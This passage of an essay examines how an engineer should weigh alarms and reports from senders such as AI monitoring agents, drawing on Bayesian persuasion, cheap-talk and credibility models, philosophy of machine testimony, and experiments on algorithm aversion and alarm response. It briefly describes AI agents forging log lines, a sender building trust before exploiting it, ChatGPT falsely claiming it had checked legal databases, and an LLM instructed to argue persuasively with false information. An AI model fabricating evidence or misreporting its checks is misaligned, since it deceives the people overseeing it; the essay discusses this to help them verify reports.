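Sometimes an honest sender has evidence and good reason not to show it. An employee who reports a theft by his boss may be the only person with access to the incriminating file, so attaching it would identify him. He may also not know whether the reader wants to hear about the theft, and *Silence is Safest* deals with this kind of uncertainty about an audience. A monitoring agent may have orders never to copy customer records into a message. Opening the evidence can also be risky for the receiver, since a link labelled as proof of a break-in may be malicious.

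The third row is the most worrying for messages from AI agents, which can invent such details as easily as report them. The engineer can expose an invented log line by opening the log, but this may take her twenty minutes, when the agent made the line up in seconds. People who receive AI-written security reports already face this problem.

Forged evidence that passes inspection is worse. If the sender can write to the access log, it can add the line before directing her to it. If forgery raised the share of false reports that pass her check from 5% to 50%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 18 to 1.8, and a confirmation would raise her probability that the report is true to only about 5%. She should therefore get the evidence from a system that the sender can't alter, such as the router's traffic records.

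Even genuine evidence can mislead if the sender chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict, and a prosecutor who wants convictions regardless. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent. She does so even though she knows how the investigation works, because a finding of guilt makes guilt as likely as innocence. When a message tells the engineer exactly where to look, she should look there and also run a check of her own choosing.

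### Talk that nobody can verify

A message the engineer can't verify may still be informative, depending on how closely the sender's interests match the engineer's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different response. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose a theft's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The engineer wants to match her response to the severity, but the security vendor wants her response to be 10 points stronger. If she believed exact figures, the vendor would report a 40 as a 50, and she would soon stop believing them. The most she can reliably learn from the vendor is whether the severity is below or above 30. She responds to "below" with 15 and to "above" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges.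 At a severity of exactly 30, the vendor wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. Below 30 it prefers the response of 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

If the vendor wanted her response to be 25 or more points too strong, nothing the vendor said could inform her. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but showed that the theorem is correct.

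This explains why a vague alarm can be more credible than a precise one. A vendor with a mild interest in alarming its customers may be honest when it calls a problem "serious", but that interest gives customers reason to doubt a score as exact as "severity 87".

A good record helps, but a sender can build one in order to exploit it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point may gain by exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage secret intelligence sources, note that in such models the agent typically builds trust for a period before exploiting it.

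Suppose an anonymous sender has given the engineer 50 accurate tips about minor faults, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that he is preparing a damaging deception. An honest sender and a patient liar would both have sent those tips, so the record leaves the 5% unchanged. The sender then reports that a theft is under way and tells her she must shut down the database. If an honest sender would have reason to send this message on 1% of nights and the liar would send it on 10%, the probability that she is dealing with the liar rises to about 34%. The earlier method of counting true and false alarms would have put the chance that this report is true at 98%, on the assumption that it is like the earlier ones.

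For an ordinary alarm, such as a smoke detector, the estimate from past counts is the better guide because the alarm doesn't plan to deceive anyone. Sobel's model applies when somebody may have taken control of the program, or when nobody knows who is sending the messages. The engineer should then check most carefully when a request has high stakes, however good the sender's record on small matters.

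### Can a machine give testimony?

The economists' models assume a sender who knows something and chooses what to say. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's output is testimony in this sense, and so about what reason anyone has to believe it.

People normally trust testimony because they think the speaker is competent and sincere. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that a chatbot can't be sincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. Magnus also argues that the ways people judge other unfamiliar sources work badly for chatbots. People can consider a source's authority, for example, but in his view a chatbot has a model of what people write, not of the world. He cites a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It answered that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. The cases didn't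 exist, and the judge fined the lawyer and a colleague.

Style isn't a reliable guide either. People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Judging whether the content is plausible helps only to rule claims out. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone could reject that answer, because Popper and Lewis aren't in the name. But a plausible answer might still be a guess, and the chatbot uses the same tone for guesses and assertions.

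People also test a source on matters they already know and trust it on the rest if it does well. Magnus found that ChatGPT could answer well about a widely discussed argument in the philosophy of science but badly about a closely related thesis. Asking the same chatbot again, or another one, adds little. Also asking a traditional source would help, but he wonders why anyone would then need the chatbot. He admits that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can never deserve trust, and asks anyone who trusts one to be able to explain why.

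His examples come from 2023, and his objection about authority is weaker for an agent that can read the network's logs. Such an agent could have checked the traffic before reporting a theft, whereas ChatGPT could not have checked the legal databases. The engineer still needs to know whether the agent did check, and she can find out from an independent record of its actions. Testing a source on familiar matters remains a problem, because an agent that is right about failing disks may still be wrong about thefts.

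Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make a more general objection, which would apply even to a very accurate machine. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. In his example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab her favourite toy and run. She has said the words without grasping what follows from them.

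They argue that only someone who can be held responsible can assert anything. A machine can't be responsible, because it can't feel remorse and nobody can meaningfully punish it, so it can't assert anything. They conclude that its "assertions" alone give nobody a reason to believe or act, and that its outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for the machine. People rarely notice this, they say, because somebody has usually vouched already, such as the manufacturer or a regulator.

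The opposing view is that people can believe a machine as they believe a thermometer, whose readings follow the temperature. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but compares them with the figures on a pocket calculator. The calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, but people still learn the answers to sums from it. He argues that users treat a chatbot's output as an answer in a kind of make-believe, and that they can learn from it when it reliably matches the facts. He quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who considers an instrument reliable if it would tend to answer questions correctly. Mallory doesn't claim that every chatbot meets this standard, since that depends on how the system works and what data it uses.

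The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sparrow and Flenady discuss Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. They accept that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. They also accept that someone with sound judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably, without understanding how it works. But they insist that the person who draws the inference is responsible for it.

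This concession weakens the claim that outputs without a human guarantor are worthless. If a smoke detector's maker has gone bankrupt and nobody else takes responsibility for the device, its alarm is still far more likely to sound during a fire than at other times, so the householder should get up. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the householder vouches for the detector herself by relying on it. But then anyone who receives a machine's report can supply the missing guarantee alone, by consulting the machine's record. Responsibility is instead useful because it gives somebody a reason to keep the detector accurate, as Grossman's warranty does.

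### An alarm that nobody can check

These views differ on how the engineer should treat a message such as the one claiming that someone copied the records last year and erased every trace. On Magnus's view, she can't count the message's fluency or plausibility in its favour, and the agent's accuracy on other topics is little evidence that the message is true, so her belief should stay close to what it was before she read it.

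Sparrow and Flenady would have the engineer ask who takes responsibility for the report. The head of security may have watched the agent for a year and be willing to do so. That is a good reason to rely on the kinds of report he could later check, but he has never been able to find out whether a report of a theft that left no trace was right. If the company simply names an employee to take the blame, that gives the engineer no evidence that the report is true, and Sparrow and Flenady object that it may be unjust to someone who couldn't have verified the claim.

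Someone who treats the agent as an instrument will look at its record, but claims nobody can check never produce a record. The engineer would have to rely on the agent's record on checkable thefts instead. That is reasonable if the agent uses the same logs and method for both kinds of claim, but much less reasonable if it reaches its conclusion about last year in some other way.

She can also look for checkable consequences of the claim. A thief who erased his traces probably left a gap in the log, and a backup from last year may still hold the missing entries. If the agent can't name any such consequence and she finds none, the report remains weak evidence, but it can still affect her decision. Suppose she had put the chance of such a theft at 0.1%, and the message raises it to 0.3%. If changing the database passwords costs $20 and would prevent a further loss of $10,000, it is worthwhile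 when the chance of theft is above 0.2%, so she should change them.

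## Experiments on improbable claims and on advisers that have been wrong

The calculations so far describe how someone should revise her belief in a report and her trust in its source. Psychologists have tested how people actually do this. In some experiments, a stranger makes a surprising claim, and the researchers measure whether people lose trust in him. In others, people watch an adviser, usually a machine, make mistakes, and then decide whether to keep taking its advice.

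### Surprising claims from strangers

Collins and colleagues ran five experiments to see which of two models better describes people. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source's word is no evidence either way, while in Olsson and Angere's, a source's word can be evidence against what it claims.

In two of the experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was on a scale from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. Some read the unexpected claim that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Others read the expected claim that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies. The speaker was a clinical nurse specialist for some participants and a drug addict for others. Each participant judged five or six claims on different topics, all equally expected or unexpected, and all from similarly reliable speakers. In two other experiments, participants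 rated the speakers instead, before and after reading their claims.

The researchers ran each version on two samples. They recruited the first mostly through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden (99 people rated claims and 131 rated speakers). The second came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks (79 people rated claims and 79 rated speakers). The table gives the average change in rating.

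| | Lund sample | Mechanical Turk sample |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim from a reliable speaker | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| Belief in a claim from an unreliable speaker | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Trust in a speaker after an expected claim | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Trust in a speaker after an unexpected claim | −1.1 | −0.2 |

Surprising claims clearly lowered trust in the Lund sample. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the drop was too small and uncertain to distinguish from no change. The claims may have surprised the Mechanical Turk participants less. Before learning who made the unexpected claims, they had rated them 4.3 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the Lund sample. A claim that seems almost as likely as not gives little reason to doubt the person who makes it.

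Collins and colleagues then tested whether a loss of trust carries over to a speaker's next claim. They divided 416 people recruited on Mechanical Turk into three groups. One group read that Michael had recommended valium for a cough, and another that he had recommended plenty of fluids. Both then read his later claim that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes, which the researchers meant to sound neither likely nor unlikely. The survey never mentioned reliability. Averaged over five such pairs of claims, people who had read a surprising first claim rated the next one 0.64 points lower than people who had read an expected one.

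The third group, used for comparison, read only the later claim. Their ratings were within 0.1 points of those from people who had first read an expected claim, and about 0.6 points above those from people who had first read a surprising one. This may mean that a surprising claim reduces trust in a speaker while an expected claim barely increases it, but the researchers considered both comparisons with this group inconclusive.

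Participants never learned that any of the claims were false, so they were reacting to surprise and not to a record of errors.

Belief in a claim fell when someone like the drug addict made it, which can't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Collins and colleagues therefore conclude that people sometimes treat a source as anti-reliable, meaning that they take its word as evidence for the opposite. But when participants first read a claim without a speaker's name, they may have given some credit to whoever wrote the survey. On learning that the claim came from a drug addict, they could have withdrawn that credit without thinking that his word made the opposite more likely. The Fluentem experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers could draw no firm conclusion about anti-reliability from it.

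### When other sources agree

In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018), Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested whether agreement from other sources restores trust in the first source. The 100 participants, from Britain and the United States, imagined watching a programme about whether the UK stock market would crash within six months. They read that the historical chance was 5%, but on average they put the chance of a crash at 29%. They rated economists' reliability at 64%.

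An economist then said she was completely certain that the market would crash. Participants now thought a crash was more likely but trusted the economist less, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. After two more economists said the same, average belief in a crash reached 65%, and trust in the first economist recovered to about 62%, although she had said nothing more. Participants also judged biologists who predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which most people already expected. Trust in the first biologist rose only slightly, from 73% to 78%, over three reports.

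Finally, participants imagined that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. If the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching, belief in the crash fell to 32% and trust in the economists to 34%. If it had an excellent reputation, the figures were 55% and 56%. Participants thus gave the economists' agreement less weight when it could have come from a shared education.

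Participants were also more cautious than the model. Given their average figures of 29% and 64%, three independent warnings should raise belief in a crash to about 90% if an unreliable economist would always predict one, and higher if an unreliable economist would do so less often. Participants may have suspected from the start that economists rely on the same data, which would make their caution sensible. Madsen and colleagues call their support for the model preliminary. They tested only two scenarios and didn't ask participants how often an unreliable economist would predict a crash.

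### Watching a forecasting model make mistakes

The participants who judged Michael and the economists never found out who was right. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people could compare a statistical model's forecasts with the correct answers. The model forecast better than the participants in every study.

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They used real application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how former students had ranked among their classmates. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers. Others watched the model make 15 forecasts, or compared its forecasts with their own. A control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus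 for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Among people who saw both, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles and their own by 27. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

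Dietvorst and colleagues then tested several possible explanations, including the bonus rule. They showed 206 people both sets of forecasts and paid them under one of three rules. People avoided the model under all three. They avoided it most when a forecast within 20 percentiles earned the bonus, because the easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts.

To test whether the model's advantage had been too small for people to care about, the researchers asked 410 people online to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as the participants, but seeing its forecasts still made people less likely to choose it. The researchers had found weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated this one with 1,036 people and got the same result. Among participants who had seen the model make better forecasts,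 the effect was statistically significant only in the larger study.

The last study tested whether people were simply defending their own forecasts. Another 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study. They too were less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform, although they seemed more willing to choose it over a stranger than the earlier participants had been to choose it over themselves.

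Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. The researchers called the reluctance to use a superior algorithm *algorithm aversion*. People who expected better could reasonably lose some confidence in a model whose forecasts missed by 23 percentiles, but abandoning it for a worse forecaster was a mistake. Even people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human. An engineer would make a similar mistake if she switched off a detector because of its false alarms and relied on her own reading of the logs, which missed more thefts.

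Unlike these participants, who had to use either the model or the human for every forecast that counted, she can keep the detector and check each alarm.

### Obvious mistakes and unfamiliar machines

Later studies examined why people react so strongly to a machine's errors. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, describe algorithm aversion as a difference in treatment, in which people trust and use an algorithm less after seeing it err than they do a human who errs. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced part of this aversion to an assumption that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. They suggest pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn, though this is a good reason to trust it again only if it has in fact learned.

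People may also judge a machine more harshly because it is new to the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, with two studies of 1,199 people in total. In the first, 594 people read that a college had used either human admissions officers or an algorithm for the past ten years, that the method was widespread, and that the college depended on it. Then either a human or the algorithm reviewed 100 old applications and missed 16 of the 30 students who had failed to graduate.

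Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were on a scale from 1 to 6. When the college normally used humans, they rated the algorithm's errors 5.0 and the human's identical errors 4.2. When it normally used the algorithm, the ratings were 4.9 and 4.6. The gap shrank mostly because people judged the human more harshly. When Tariq and colleagues asked which method the state should prefer in future, describing the algorithm as the normal choice could even turn people against a human who had erred. If these results carry over to alarms, people may blame a newly installed AI agent for an error they would overlook in a smoke detector.

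*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, presented by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman at a conference in 2026, reports four experiments on mistakes that even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make such a mistake. Equally large errors that were harder to spot had less effect, both for a statistical model that estimated quantities and for a language model that answered reasoning questions.

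In both of those experiments, people avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had. Müller-Trede and colleagues also repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion and concluded that blatant mistakes contributed to its result. Some of what looks like algorithm aversion may therefore be an ordinary reaction to any adviser who gets something obviously wrong, rather than a special intolerance for machines. The conference abstract reports no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much of the aversion this reaction explains.

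An obvious mistake can be unimportant. Suppose an AI agent accurately reports a real theft but gets today's date wrong. The engineer notices the date at once, but she might need an hour to discover that another report, with every date correct, describes a theft that never happened. If she judges the agent only by the errors she can spot quickly, she may trust the false report.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

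A language model can argue for its answer, while a statistical model produces only a number. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to a language model after it has been right or wrong several times.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers assigned the model an answer to each question and instructed it to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible, even with false information.

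In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students received *ground-truth feedback*, meaning that after each conversation they learned the correct answer from a source other than the adviser. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they switched 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

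Another 128 students went through the same procedure without feedback and switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, respectively. Four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence on them.

These two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third with 420 students and decided at random who received feedback. They also made persuasion harder by having the adviser argue against a correct answer on the fifth question, which participants had given with an average confidence of 95%. Half the participants had conversations as before, and the rest saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. The table shows how often people switched on the fifth question.

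| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the helpful adviser far more often than the unhelpful one. Without it, they followed the unhelpful adviser slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but that difference could easily be chance. Feedback also had an effect when people saw only hints, so they didn't need a conversation to learn from the adviser's record.

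Two thirds (67%) of these participants gave up a correct answer because the adviser had been right four times before. In Sobel's model of credibility, a sender exploits this kind of trust after building a record of accuracy. But trusting the adviser was reasonable. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. By the earlier method of counting true and false reports, an adviser with four right answers out of four has a 5/6 chance of being right again. If it disagrees with someone whose confident answers are right 55% of the time, its answer has about an 80% chance of being correct. For an adviser with four wrong answers out of four, the same calculation gives about 14%.

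The 61% in the first experiment is harder to justify. Those students had just seen the adviser get four questions wrong, and most still took its advice on the fifth. On two-choice questions, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Yet the students were less willing to treat this adviser as anti-reliable than people in Collins and colleagues' experiments were with a drug addict, whose record they had never seen. The adviser's arguments may explain this. In the third experiment, where people were confident of their own answers, an adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 21% of them in conversation but only 6% with a hint.

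### Noticing an error without blaming the adviser

Participants without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Yet by the fifth question they trusted it no less than people whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

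People sometimes judged the adviser's accuracy better than their use of its advice suggested. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 3.0 to the adviser that had always been right and 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong, but followed both equally. Asking the engineer whether she trusts a program would therefore not show whether she follows it.

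Even with feedback, students couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. The researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them, but the students rated this about as likely as an honest error. An engineer needs to know the difference, because a detector that reads a corrupted log needs repair, while one that an intruder controls may be hiding a theft.

### Human advisers and the persuasive power of truth

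In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer language model with human advisers, using adults recruited online. In the human condition, one participant tried to persuade another of an assigned answer. All 263 people who received advice got feedback, and their adviser had been either always right or right half the time.

Across all conversations, people's final answers matched the language model's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, people switched to the language model's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The human advisers' record made little difference, as people switched to their answers 51% and 45% of the time, respectively.

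This doesn't mean that people generally trust machines more than humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't understand the answer they had to defend. Even when that answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with 5% for the language model. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A good record may not help an adviser who defends a correct answer with obviously false claims. Participants also didn't know whether their adviser was human. Almost everyone who talked to the language model recognised it as an AI, but about half of those who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI too.

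Conversation could help people judge an adviser if true answers were easier to defend than false ones. Jones and colleagues found no sign of this on the fifth question when people were unsure of their own answers. When people were confident, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one. The language model's rates were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

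The researchers then pooled 677 disagreements with language models from all four experiments. True answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. True answers had no such advantage when they were given as one-line hints, which suggests that people needed to hear the arguments to detect the weak ones. People who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder.

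The models may also have argued less well for false answers because they would not have chosen those answers themselves. The language model gave up and agreed with the participant in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend a true one. An AI agent that mistakes a backup for a theft would not have this difficulty, because it reached the false answer itself. Its report might be just as persuasive as a correct one.

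### When a record of error matters

People in the forecasting studies abandoned a good model after a few mistakes, while people without feedback kept following an adviser that was never right. These results are consistent because the participants had different information. Everyone who watched the forecasting model also saw the correct answers, so they could tell when it was wrong. People who talked to a language model without feedback had only their own doubts about its answers, which rarely proved it wrong.

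Blatant mistakes are an intermediate case, because people can see that the adviser is wrong without being told. Past errors thus lower trust when people learn of them, whether from feedback or from their own knowledge.

In both kinds of experiment, people seem to have trusted the machine before seeing how well it performed. Participants who hadn't seen the forecasting model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. In the online experiment with human advisers, people accepted the language model's answer in 83% of first disagreements. Someone who never finds out which of a machine's reports were false may therefore go on believing it.

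The form of the advice also affects how many errors people see. A forecast of a student's percentile is almost never exactly right, so people see even an excellent model miss nearly every time. With two-choice answers, an adviser can be right four times in a row. An alarm labeled only "theft" is more like a two-choice answer, but the engineer has to investigate to find out whether it was right. If she closes a false report without investigating, she won't count the error when she judges the program.

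It is uncertain how far these findings apply to urgent alarms, because the participants were forecasting grades, answering quiz questions and judging everyday claims. In most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, about half of the disputed answers were true by design, while an engineer may have to judge whether a theft with a 1% chance has happened. Jones and colleagues also told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so, but an engineer can check the logs.

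Mistakes cost these participants at most a few dollars in lost bonuses. They also had to adopt the adviser's answer as their own in order to follow it, whereas the engineer can act on a report that she thinks is probably false.

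## Experiments on alarms that are often false

The engineer has other work to do when the alarm sounds and little time to respond. Psychologists who study alarms recreate this by giving people two tasks at once. The main task, such as holding a drifting dot on a target with a joystick, needs constant attention. The second is to watch for faults with the help of an alarm. The researchers set the share of alarms that are true, then record how people respond to the alarms and how well they do the main task.

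Because participants have a main task, checking an alarm takes time away from other work. Someone with nothing else to do could investigate every alarm.

### Responding to only some of the alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to alarms after earlier false ones. Alarm researchers took the name from Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In a 1995 experiment, Getty and colleagues measured how often alarms had to be false before people slowed down. People mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, and slowly when only 25% were, according to the summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014).

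In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and measured whether they responded. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. This is called *probability matching*. The other 10% answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described the same matching in a 1995 article that later researchers often cite.

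Matching is usually a mistake, though it looks like a fair compromise. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true, nothing distinguishes the true ones, and every wrong decision is equally harmful. Ignoring all of them leads to 30 mistakes, and answering all of them leads to 70. Answering 30 at random leads to 42 mistakes on average, because it means answering 21 false alarms and ignoring 21 true ones.

If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, answering every alarm is best, and matching (answering alarms only as often as they are true) can be almost as bad as ignoring them all. For example, suppose 9 of 100 alarms from the engineer's program are true, and locking an account costs $100 and prevents a $10,000 loss if the theft is real.

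| Alarms answered | Cost of locking accounts | Losses from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 9 at random | $900 | $81,900 | $82,800 |
| None | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

In general, let p be the share of alarms that are true, q the share that she answers, C the cost of responding and L the loss that a response prevents. Her average cost per alarm is then

qC + (1 − q)pL

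This either rises or falls steadily as q rises, so she loses least by answering every alarm or none, unless C equals pL, in which case her response rate makes no difference.

### When nobody can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with a total of 256 students, to see what changes when people can check an alarm before responding. The students played operators in a chemical plant. Their main task was to work out in their heads how much of each chemical to order. Meanwhile, containers of the finished product passed an inspection point at about six a minute. An alarm system showed a green light to indicate a good container and a red light to indicate a faulty one, and participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

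Every group used the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The groups differed only in how common faults were, from 5% of containers in one group to 81% in another. As a result, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the detector's actual figures. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether a miss or a false alarm.

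In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second round of 100 containers, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of them.

These averages resemble probability matching, at least for the less reliable alarms, but many students did something else. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, three answered every alarm, and the other 16 answered some and ignored others. These last 16 tended to answer more alarms than matching would predict. Those whose alarms were true half the time answered 66% of them.

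Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found that people can move away from mixed responses as they gain experience. They had 41 students steer a dot while watching drone photographs for people, with an alarm that was true 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, the share of alarms that students followed without looking at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. But the average of 54% described few of the students, because by the last 25 trials about three quarters of them either followed nearly every alarm without looking or almost never did so. This may partly explain why Manzey and colleagues, who gave people long practice and exact figures, saw less matching than Bliss did.

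Ignoring the alarms was reasonable under the rules of the first experiment. When fewer than half were true, ignoring them all earned the most points. When exactly half were true, every response rate earned the same on average, and ignoring the alarms left more time for arithmetic. The three groups with the less reliable alarms completed more orders than the other two.

In a real plant, the same behaviour could be disastrous, because missing a fault may do far more harm than responding needlessly. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators be required to respond to every alarm when nobody can check it and a miss would be very harmful. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for alerts from their collision-avoidance system.

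### When people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image of the container that showed for certain whether it was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check mostly when about half the alarms were true and the uncertainty was greatest, and to keep ignoring alarms that were nearly always false.

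The students checked most alarms even when only 10% were true. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two of the 32 students ignored more than half of the alarms in the second round, and none ignored 90% of them. Most students left some alarms unchecked only when 90% were true, and even then many checked a substantial share.

The groups whose alarms were most often false made the best decisions, because people who trust an alarm enough to skip the check also accept its errors. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded correctly to 98% of them, compared with 82% for those whose alarms were true 70% of the time.

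Checking left students less time for arithmetic. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students completed about 61 orders per round, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Each order was worth 1.5 points, and students in those groups of the first experiment had completed one about every ten seconds, so each check meant losing a little over one point from arithmetic. When half the alarms were true, checking one instead of ignoring it gained two points on average, so checking was worthwhile. When 10% were true, it gained only 0.4 points, so under the rules of the game those students checked too much.

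The students seem to have found a miss worse than a false alarm, although each lost them two points. They often accepted a 10% risk of responding to a false alarm when 90% of alarms were true, but rarely accepted a 10% risk of ignoring a real fault when only 10% were true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem more serious. Alternatively, people may find it more forgivable to follow a false alarm than to ignore a true one.

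### More effort and more work

The third experiment made checking harder. Its 60 students had to look at both the temperature and the pressure of a container, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often than the students in the second experiment, but the pattern was the same. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one whose alarms were true 90% of the time. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

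The fourth experiment used the shorter check again but gave another 60 students a third job, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The extra job had a larger effect. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% of alarms were true, students followed most of them without checking. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% were true.

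| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Checking impossible | Ignored about 84% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 seconds | Checked most |
| 3 | 60 | 14 seconds | Checked most |
| 4, with a third task | 60 | 8 seconds | Ignored most |

The extra job also made students check green lights less often. In the groups where 93% of green lights were correct, students checked about 40% of them in the second experiment but about 9% in the fourth.

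A low share of true alarms does not by itself make people ignore them. The cry-wolf effect was strong when people could only guess whether an alarm was true, almost disappeared when they could check, and partly returned when they were busy. An engineer who gets a checkable report on a quiet night will probably check it, even if the program that sent it has often been wrong. She is more likely to dismiss the same report while repairing a failed server.

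The students in these experiments responded with a few clicks, while responding to a real alarm often takes a lot of work, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people follow alarms that are usually true. The students' check also never gave a wrong answer, and Manzey and colleagues leave open how good a check must be to have the same effect. The engineer's traffic records miss some thefts and seem to confirm some false reports, so she has less to gain from checking than the students did.

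### What false alarms do to trust in silence

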